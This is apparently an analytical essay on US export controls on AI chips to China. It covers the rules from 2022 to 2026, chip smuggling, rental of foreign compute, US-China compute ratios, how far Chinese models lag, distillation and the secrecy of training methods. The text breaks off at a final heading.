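| November 2026 | Limits on renting compute to Chinese companies, and formal repeal of the diffusion rule |

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling otherwise similar chips to China for about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, extended the controls to such chips by dropping the connection test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau's companion rule (2023) revised the controls on chipmaking tools.

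Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limit. Its TPP was about 2,400, but it had fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. In each of these periods, Chinese companies could legally stockpile chips that a later rule would ban.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to HBM and to more goods made outside the United States. A month later, under the outgoing Biden administration, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with exceptions for close allies. It also controlled the weights of some closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect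 AI*, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The Trump administration abandoned it that same week, before its effects could be observed.

Another rule from January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), remained in effect. It set out how chip factories and packaging companies should check who their customers were. A few months earlier, analysts had taken apart a Huawei AI processor and found a part made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, since 2020.

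In July 2025 the United States reversed its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, but this did not put many more chips in the country. In August Beijing told companies to stop buying H20s, citing security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that this left about 700,000 of the chips idle.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that China could buy the H200, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials seem to have based the TPP limit on existing products, since AMD's MI325X, which is comparable to the H200, has a TPP of about 20,919. For each product, shipments to China and Macau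 may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The chips pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government charges a 25 percent tariff on them. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) dates the tariff to the day after the rule came out. The government therefore earns money from every sale it judges safe enough to approve.

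### How many H200s arrived

In February 2026 another Commerce official said Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each. Nvidia had still delivered none, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

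Shipments then grew, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers all Hopper chips, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not disclose the H200's share. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these sales but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

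Earlier that month, people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 on the unofficial Chinese market in October, roughly three times its price a year earlier. At the earlier price, about $37,500 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. For that sum to cover 600,000 chips, each would have to cost $4,000. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another quarter, another supplier may have provided part of the stock, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

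Far fewer H200s have reached the mainland. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 over a few months, and small quantities came through intermediaries. Chinese officials had reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run the models on Chinese chips. Beijing had also considered making buyers take a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January, Beijing told some companies it would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research (Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026)).

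The shortage of H200s in 2026 was thus largely Beijing's choice, so it would be misleading to count it as a delay caused by American controls. But the shortage is connected to the controls, because Chinese officials say they worry about depending on American technology, and they would have less reason to worry if Washington had not cut off supplies before.

Chinese companies also kept buying weaker chips that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Orders of that size suggest the companies still want far more compute than they can get.

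### Smuggling

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual method, which divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processor speed, even though its memory is better.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents, which is close to the low end of the range. Estimates above that number rely on inferences about undetected smuggling.

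In an earlier paper published by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If this median and the later study's are both roughly right, smuggling grew considerably in 2025, though the two studies count in different units.

Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion sent to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $37,500 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. A sixfold difference in one product is large, although trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods changing hands in a third port.

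Some buyers make little effort to hide their purchases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts. This is too few to affect China's total computing power, but the buyers evidently did not expect trouble from their own government.

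The United States has few people to enforce its export controls. In his written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said his enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials abroad, and asked for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. He was arguing for a bigger budget, so he had reason to stress how limited his resources were. He also pointed to penalties that had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and to charges against three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia.

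Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls, but buyers are paying three times last year's price, a sign that they can't easily get the hardware elsewhere. Worldwide demand for AI chips may explain some of the increase, and Beijing's own import limits must have added to it. In October, a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan, over three times as much as the H200 server.

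### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore and train its models just as well. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was one of the businesses renting out chips this way. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips during these years.

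Renting computing capacity to Chinese companies appeared to be legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider sends nothing to the customer. Nobody has a good figure for how much Chinese companies rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 essay, notes that there was no cap on how much a customer could rent and that providers did not share their numbers.

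The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new limits on renting might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If that is roughly right, foreign data centres serving Chinese customers were buying far more from Nvidia than China was buying under licence. Some of those data centres also serve other customers, so the whole amount can't be counted as Chinese computing power. Nvidia expected no loss of revenue because other buyers were waiting for the chips.

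The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule setting the limits in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 of the newer B200s, so the rule covers even fairly modest clusters. If a cluster is split between digitally linked sites, they all count towards the same total. An exporter that can't find out who a data centre's customers are must assume that they are Chinese companies.

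The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American-linked buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates and describes new limits on factories that make advanced chips for designers that lack official approval.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay there are not exported, so Chinese companies can apparently still rent from them. The bureau may also lack the legal power to control renting at all. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to grant it this power, apparently because it thought it needed the bill. The bureau now argues that a 2023 rule already banned some of this renting, which surprised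 companies that had relied on its advice.

### China's own chips

Estimates of Huawei's output agree that it is small compared with Nvidia's.

| Source | Year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | About 200,000 advanced chips |
| *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* | 2025 | 5.3% of Nvidia's capacity |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Under 4% of the compute Nvidia produces |
| *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* | 2027 | 2.2% of Nvidia's capacity |
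| Epoch AI | 2028 | Around 1%, without foreign memory |

Kessler's figure appears in a letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) sent to the Commerce Secretary to argue against H20 sales. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) takes its percentages from another source. According to that paper, the H200 is slightly more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so 200,000 910Cs would be worth somewhat less than 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in more than three times that much computing power by the end of 2025.

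Huawei's share can fall even as it makes more chips, if Nvidia's output grows faster. For example, if Nvidia doubled its output every year from 2025 to 2027, Huawei's share could fall from 5.3 to 2.2 percent while its own output rose by about two-thirds.

Shortages of manufacturing capacity and memory limit China's output of AI chips. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large processors, a 30 percent yield gives 18 good ones, and a 60 percent yield gives 36 from the same machines. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so every outside estimate of Chinese output depends on a guess about them.

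Memory may now be the tightest limit on China's supply of computing power. Chinese companies are trying to make their own high-bandwidth memory but started years behind Korean companies. Epoch AI's projection for 2028, around 1 percent, is the lowest in the table and assumes that Huawei has no access to foreign memory.

Controls on tools and memory therefore seem to account for much of the limit on China's chip production, though they too are sometimes evaded. Kessler reported a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, over the illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment. Some of Huawei's output has also relied on foreign manufacturing, as the TSMC part showed.

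Weaker software also holds back Chinese chips, so one with the same peak speed as an H100 will usually do less useful work. Unit counts don't reflect this difference. Nvidia's programming tools have been the standard for years. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

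### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Opponents argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. A Chinese internet company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money, large production runs and customers who report bugs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made this argument for years. American officials apparently came to accept part of it. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they hoped H200 sales would slow China's push for independence.

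The usual reply is that the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for much greater self-sufficiency in core components. Both came before the American measures against Huawei in 2019.

The reply is correct about the government but less convincing about Chinese companies. Before the controls, Alibaba and Tencent could ignore Beijing's wishes and buy better foreign chips. The controls gave them the same interest in a domestic supplier that their government already had. This probably brought Huawei customers and engineering effort it would not otherwise have had.

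Selling chips now wouldn't necessarily undo the effect. When Washington allowed H20 and H200 sales, Beijing restricted purchases to maintain demand for Chinese chips. Huang's argument may have been good in 2022 but too late to act on by 2026.

Extra demand also helps a factory only if it can make more chips. In 2026 Huawei had enough customers but was short of manufacturing capacity and memory. The Select Committee argued that a ban on the H20 was unlikely just to shift demand to Chinese companies, because they could not match Nvidia's scale. As long as the controls on tools and memory remain effective, a ban on finished chips can reduce China's compute by much more than it increases domestic output.

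It is less certain that the controls will work in the long term. If Chinese companies develop good lithography machines and memory, partly because they could not buy foreign ones, China could have an industry that export controls cannot affect. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* says that the performance gap caused by the controls is unlikely to last long, and that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading eventually. The projections of Huawei's share suggest otherwise, at least until 2028.

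Most of the companies in this debate would gain or lose money from the outcome. Nvidia and AMD want to sell chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed a bill to require new security mechanisms on chips, calling them untested and possibly infeasible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, urged the government in 2025 to keep strict controls and the diffusion rule, which would leave its Chinese competitors with less compute. Huawei also gains from a ban on Nvidia's chips, whichever government imposes it. These financial interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, but they are a reason to prefer counts of chips to anyone's predictions.

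### The compute ratio

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself.

The smuggling study allows a rough check. The documented cases amount to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had obtained legally or made at home by the end of 2025. That implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.2 million, including whatever companies stockpiled before each ban. Adding the smuggled chips brings China's total to about 1.5 million. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and 72 percent of 15 million is 10.8 million.

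| Smuggled chips | China's total | US-China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | About 7 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | About 6 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | About 4 to 1 |

The true ratios could be somewhat higher, because 15 million is a minimum for the world total. The gap has probably widened since. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million by May, and most of the large new data centres were American. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the middle estimate for all of China.

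These figures count chips by location, so they leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. About 18 percent of the world's compute, or 2.7 million H100-equivalents, was in neither country, and Chinese companies could have rented only part of it. If they rented one million, the middle estimate would fall from about 6:1 to just under 4:1.

The controls did not cause the whole gap. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought less compute even in an open market. But Nvidia and AMD applied to sell Chinese-linked companies more than 3.4 million H200-class chips, nearly twice China's entire stock at the end of 2025. If all of those chips had arrived, the ratio would have been about two to one, though the applications may overstate demand because companies sometimes ask for more than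 they expect to get.

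## Whether fewer chips mean later AI capability

At the end of 2025, China had perhaps a sixth of the computing power of the United States. How far this sets back its AI models depends on how fast the whole field is growing. A company that needs six times its present compute to match a rival's latest model will do so in about a year if its compute grows fivefold annually, and sooner if training methods also improve.

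### From a compute ratio to a lag

Researchers use the term "effective compute" for compute multiplied by the gain from better training methods since a chosen start date. If a company's methods now get the same result from a third of the chips, it has tripled its effective compute without buying more chips.

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year and its methods improve by a factor of a. The follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, grows equally fast and learns every new method at once. To match what the leader has today, it must multiply its effective compute by k, which takes L years:

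(g × a)^L = k, so L = ln k / ln(g × a)

If compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold each year, a tenfold shortage means a lag of ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If methods did not improve (a = 1), the lag would be about 17 months. Both growth rates are rough figures for recent years, and the rate for methods is much less certain.

| Leader's compute advantage (k) | Lag if methods improve threefold a year | Lag if methods stand still |
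|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 6 | 8 months | 13 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 17 months |
| 20 | 13 months | 22 months |

Because of the logarithm, halving the follower's compute adds three months to its lag (with a = 3), whether it starts level with the leader or far behind. Even a very effective embargo would therefore produce a lag that sounds small.

### Testing the assumptions

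Published estimates allow a rough check on a. According to a table Epoch AI compiled in May 2026, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 21 trillion trillion operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took about 3.3 trillion trillion. Yet V3 scored 133 to GPT-4's 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. V3 did better with less than a sixth of the compute 21 months later, which implies that methods improved at least 2.8-fold a year. One pair of models isn't enough to settle the figure, but it makes threefold look reasonable.

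Equal growth is harder to assume, since forecasters expect Huawei's output of AI chips to shrink relative to Nvidia's. Suppose the leader starts with ten times the follower's compute, and its compute grows fivefold a year while the follower's grows threefold. Measured by how long ago the leader had the same effective compute, the follower is 10 months behind at first, about 12 after one year and 15 after two. The lag grows slowly enough that testers might not notice the change for some time.

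The follower may also learn methods late. If each one reaches it m years after the leader has it, the lag becomes

L = (ln k + m × ln a) / ln(g × a)

At the same growth rates, getting every method a year late adds about five months to the follower's delay. This calculation leaves out the work of adopting each method, which the follower has to test and adapt to its own chips. Those experiments take compute, so a company short of compute may fall behind in methods as well.

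A model's ability also depends less closely on compute than the formula assumes. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used about 120 times as much compute for Grok 4 (July 2025) as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), yet the two scored within a point of each other. OpenAI used about an eighth of Grok 4's compute for GPT-5, which scored higher than both. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be wildly wrong for the three models' scores to closely match their compute.

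The formula overestimates the lag between real companies. GPT-5 took about 16 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.2, which should mean a lag of 12 months, but V3.2 appeared seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3, which had a similar score. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. That implies a lag of at least 10 months, but a model that Zhipu (now called Z.ai) released in June 2026 was about six months behind.

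Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers and run experiments, so its advantage in training compute is smaller. Followers can also copy some results with little compute, and some of their benchmark scores may overstate their models' capabilities.

### How far behind the models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Two government bodies run their own tests. In July, the British AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which gives a gap of 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind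 the American frontier, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for that model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results.

| Tester | Date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023, general index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
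| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
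| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Half of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two gaps usually look alike because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, and American companies sometimes release open-weight models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5, and the open model scored nine points lower. That gap resulted from OpenAI's choice of what to release, not from export controls.

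The measured gap also depends on the method used to calculate it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so the Chinese model was five or eight months behind, depending on which American model is used for comparison. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through the American scores and read off the date when it reached the Chinese model's score.

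Epoch's estimate of four months comes from a lenient rule, and six or seven months would also be fair readings of much the same data. For each day, Epoch's analysts randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points, and Epoch later found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, eight points takes about seven months.

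### Public benchmarks and hidden ones

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closest to GPT-5, which was released eight months before V4 Pro. The results differed because CAISI used a different set of benchmarks, which it had committed to in advance and which included two that developers could not have trained on.

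| Test | Open to developers? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Stanford mathematics problems | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |

When every model scores above 90 percent, a test can't separate them, so part of the contrast comes from difficulty rather than secrecy. To combine the results, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

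chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. By these estimates, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

The essay *How far behind are open models?* likewise concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate it, because people with private tests often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may lower the scores. This concern hardly applies to CAISI, which ran the models on servers it rented and first reproduced some of the developers' published results.

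A small percentage lead in AI can represent several months of work. Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap between the US and China as "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Only weeks later, CAISI measured the gap at eight months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, revived the argument. The model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one widely used ranking. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the lag was six months and thought it was at least four, partly because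 Moonshot's published scores came from letting K3 work much longer than its rivals did.

The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested K3 on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't estimate the gap in months, but K3 was far behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on about half. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts that remark with K3's release ten weeks later. K3 rivals American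 models on general benchmarks, but this doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, which was about cyber. However, Amodei has a business interest in the controls.

Most of this evidence fits a gap in general ability of about six months, give or take a few months. The gap could be larger, because American companies don't always release their best models and outsiders can't test the unreleased ones.

### What DeepSeek showed

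DeepSeek made many people doubt that the controls worked. In its technical report on V3, the company said the final training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, so comparing it with an American company's whole budget is a mistake.

V3 was still efficient. Epoch's estimates suggest that it used about an eighth of the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that came out six months earlier and scored slightly lower. If methods improve threefold a year, six months of progress should cut the compute needed by only about 40 percent. DeepSeek may have been unusually good, it may have learned from other companies' models, or Epoch's figure for Claude, which it also calls speculative, may be too high.

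DeepSeek's V3 is weak evidence about the controls because it was trained on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slowed connections that companies in China could buy legally until late 2023. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to keep the chips busy while data moved between them. This addressed the limit that the first rules had placed on connection speed, but it didn't show what a company could do without good chips.

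DeepSeek has described compute as a constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also guessed that the best Chinese companies needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and their use of data were each half as efficient. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report says that the model knows less about the world than leading closed models because the company used less compute to train it. This complaint is specific, and the company had little to gain from telling Washington that export controls were hurting it, though a developer might blame chips for shortcomings that have other causes.

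A shortage that forces engineers to use chips more efficiently might help them in the long run, but an American company can read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same methods to many more chips. Efficiency gains that everyone shares raise a in the formula without changing k. The lag shortens slightly because the whole field moves faster, while the leader remains as far ahead in effective compute as before.

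### Distillation

Companies can also make up for missing compute by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, its model trained to reason at length before answering, directly compares two ways of improving a smaller model made by Alibaba. The smaller model solved 47 percent of the questions in a difficult American mathematics contest after practising on problems and learning from its own successes, and 73 percent after training on answers that R1 had written. The second method also cost much less, not counting the cost of developing R1.

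American companies say that Chinese ones train models on the output of American models without permission. OpenAI claimed in early 2025 to have evidence against DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that by July such accusations had brought new threats from the Trump administration. The accusers compete with the accused and hold most of the evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the copying helped. DeepSeek has said that its training data from the web contained text written by OpenAI's models, which would give it some benefit without any deliberate copying.

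Skill is a competing explanation. The simplest reason Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives for so small a model matching the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its job and has been building such models since 2021. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that it had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Another model's answers and a company's own experience are both most useful in that stage, so we can't tell from the announcement which produced the gains.

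Distillation has limits that help explain the uneven results. A lab can't distill a model before its owner releases it, so some lag always remains, as it did when Soviet engineers copied IBM's computers. The new model also learns only from what the original outputs. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so there are fewer good answers to copy, which might be why K3 did better on general benchmarks than on cyber tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as a possible reason for the weak cyber results, but nobody has published the training data that would confirm it.

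### Training, experiments and serving users

China's total stock of chips is large enough for almost any single training run. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that. At this rate, a run of the size Epoch estimates for GPT-5 would occupy about 21,000 H100s, roughly 1 percent of the compute in China at the end of 2025, for three months. DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 chips.

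A company has fewer chips for training if it must share the country's supply with many others and also needs chips for other work. Before a large run, researchers test many ideas on smaller models, and most fail. With a tenth of the compute, they can test fewer ideas, or must use models so small that the results may not hold for larger ones. Followers can make up for some of this by learning from published papers which experiments worked. The controls therefore probably limit experiments more than they limit a final run of V3's size. A run at the scale of Grok 4, though, would need about 160,000 chips for three months, and few Chinese companies could assemble that many.

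Serving users takes compute for as long as people use the model, and chips used for serving are unavailable for research. Reasoning models need more chips because they write long chains of thought before answering. On tasks that both models always solved, China's DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 at their developers' advertised prices, according to UK AISI. Such low prices don't show that Chinese developers have enough chips to serve users, because prices also reflect competition and profit margins, and a cheap service can still be slow or turn customers away.

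Open weights also ease the chip shortage abroad, because an American company can download a Chinese model and run it on its own Nvidia chips, as CAISI did. Export controls therefore do little to limit how many foreigners use Chinese models, though they limit what Chinese companies earn from serving those models. Inside China, companies have to meet the shortage with domestic chips, which Beijing already wanted them to use for running models.

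### Keeping training methods secret

American AI companies used to publish their methods, and now they mostly don't. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, compute and training method. Epoch's 2026 table gives no training compute for most recent American models, but has fairly confident estimates for many Chinese ones. These details are trade secrets rather than classified information, and the companies keep them from each other as much as from China.

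Under the formula, secrecy that delayed every method by a year would add about five months to a Chinese lag, the same as taking away two-thirds of China's compute. It would not require customs enforcement or giving up chip sales.

Companies probably cannot keep methods secret for that long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, and hid its full chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and published its training method, which relied on rewarding the model for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. R1 scored 139 on Epoch's index, ahead of OpenAI's first small reasoning model, o1-mini, from four months earlier (137), but behind OpenAI's best, the full o1 from December (143). *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a different test, calls R1 the first really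 capable open reasoning model but says it had not fully caught up.

The four months are counted from OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI must have had the method for some time before that. Rivals learned from the announcement that the approach worked, just as other countries learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked. OpenAI might have kept the secret longer by using the model only internally, but then it could not have sold it.

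Knowledge leaves a laboratory in several ways:

- Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. American companies hire each other's staff, which spreads methods slowly and expensively.
- Papers spread methods faster. Several Chinese companies started serious work on such models only after DeepSeek had published its own, and many needed just six months to get close to the best open models, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Willison (2025) quotes.
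- The product itself gives something away, because anyone who buys access can study its answers.

The case for guarding methods is stronger for those that outsiders don't know to look for. Reasoning was an obvious feature of o1, but a way of filtering data, or of keeping a large training run from failing halfway, leaves no clear trace in a model's answers. In cryptography, outsiders took a few years to solve a problem they knew about, but about 16 to find an attack they had not suspected. Companies may hold such secrets now, and comparisons of release dates would not reveal them.

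Secrecy also has a drawback for the American side. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI presumably repeat many of each other's experiments, while Chinese companies can build on DeepSeek's papers. American companies can read those papers too, so China helps its rivals by publishing. General Groves warned about one side publishing while the other stays silent, a warning that would today apply mainly to China. How much time each side gains or loses is unknown.

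### How much of the lag the controls caused

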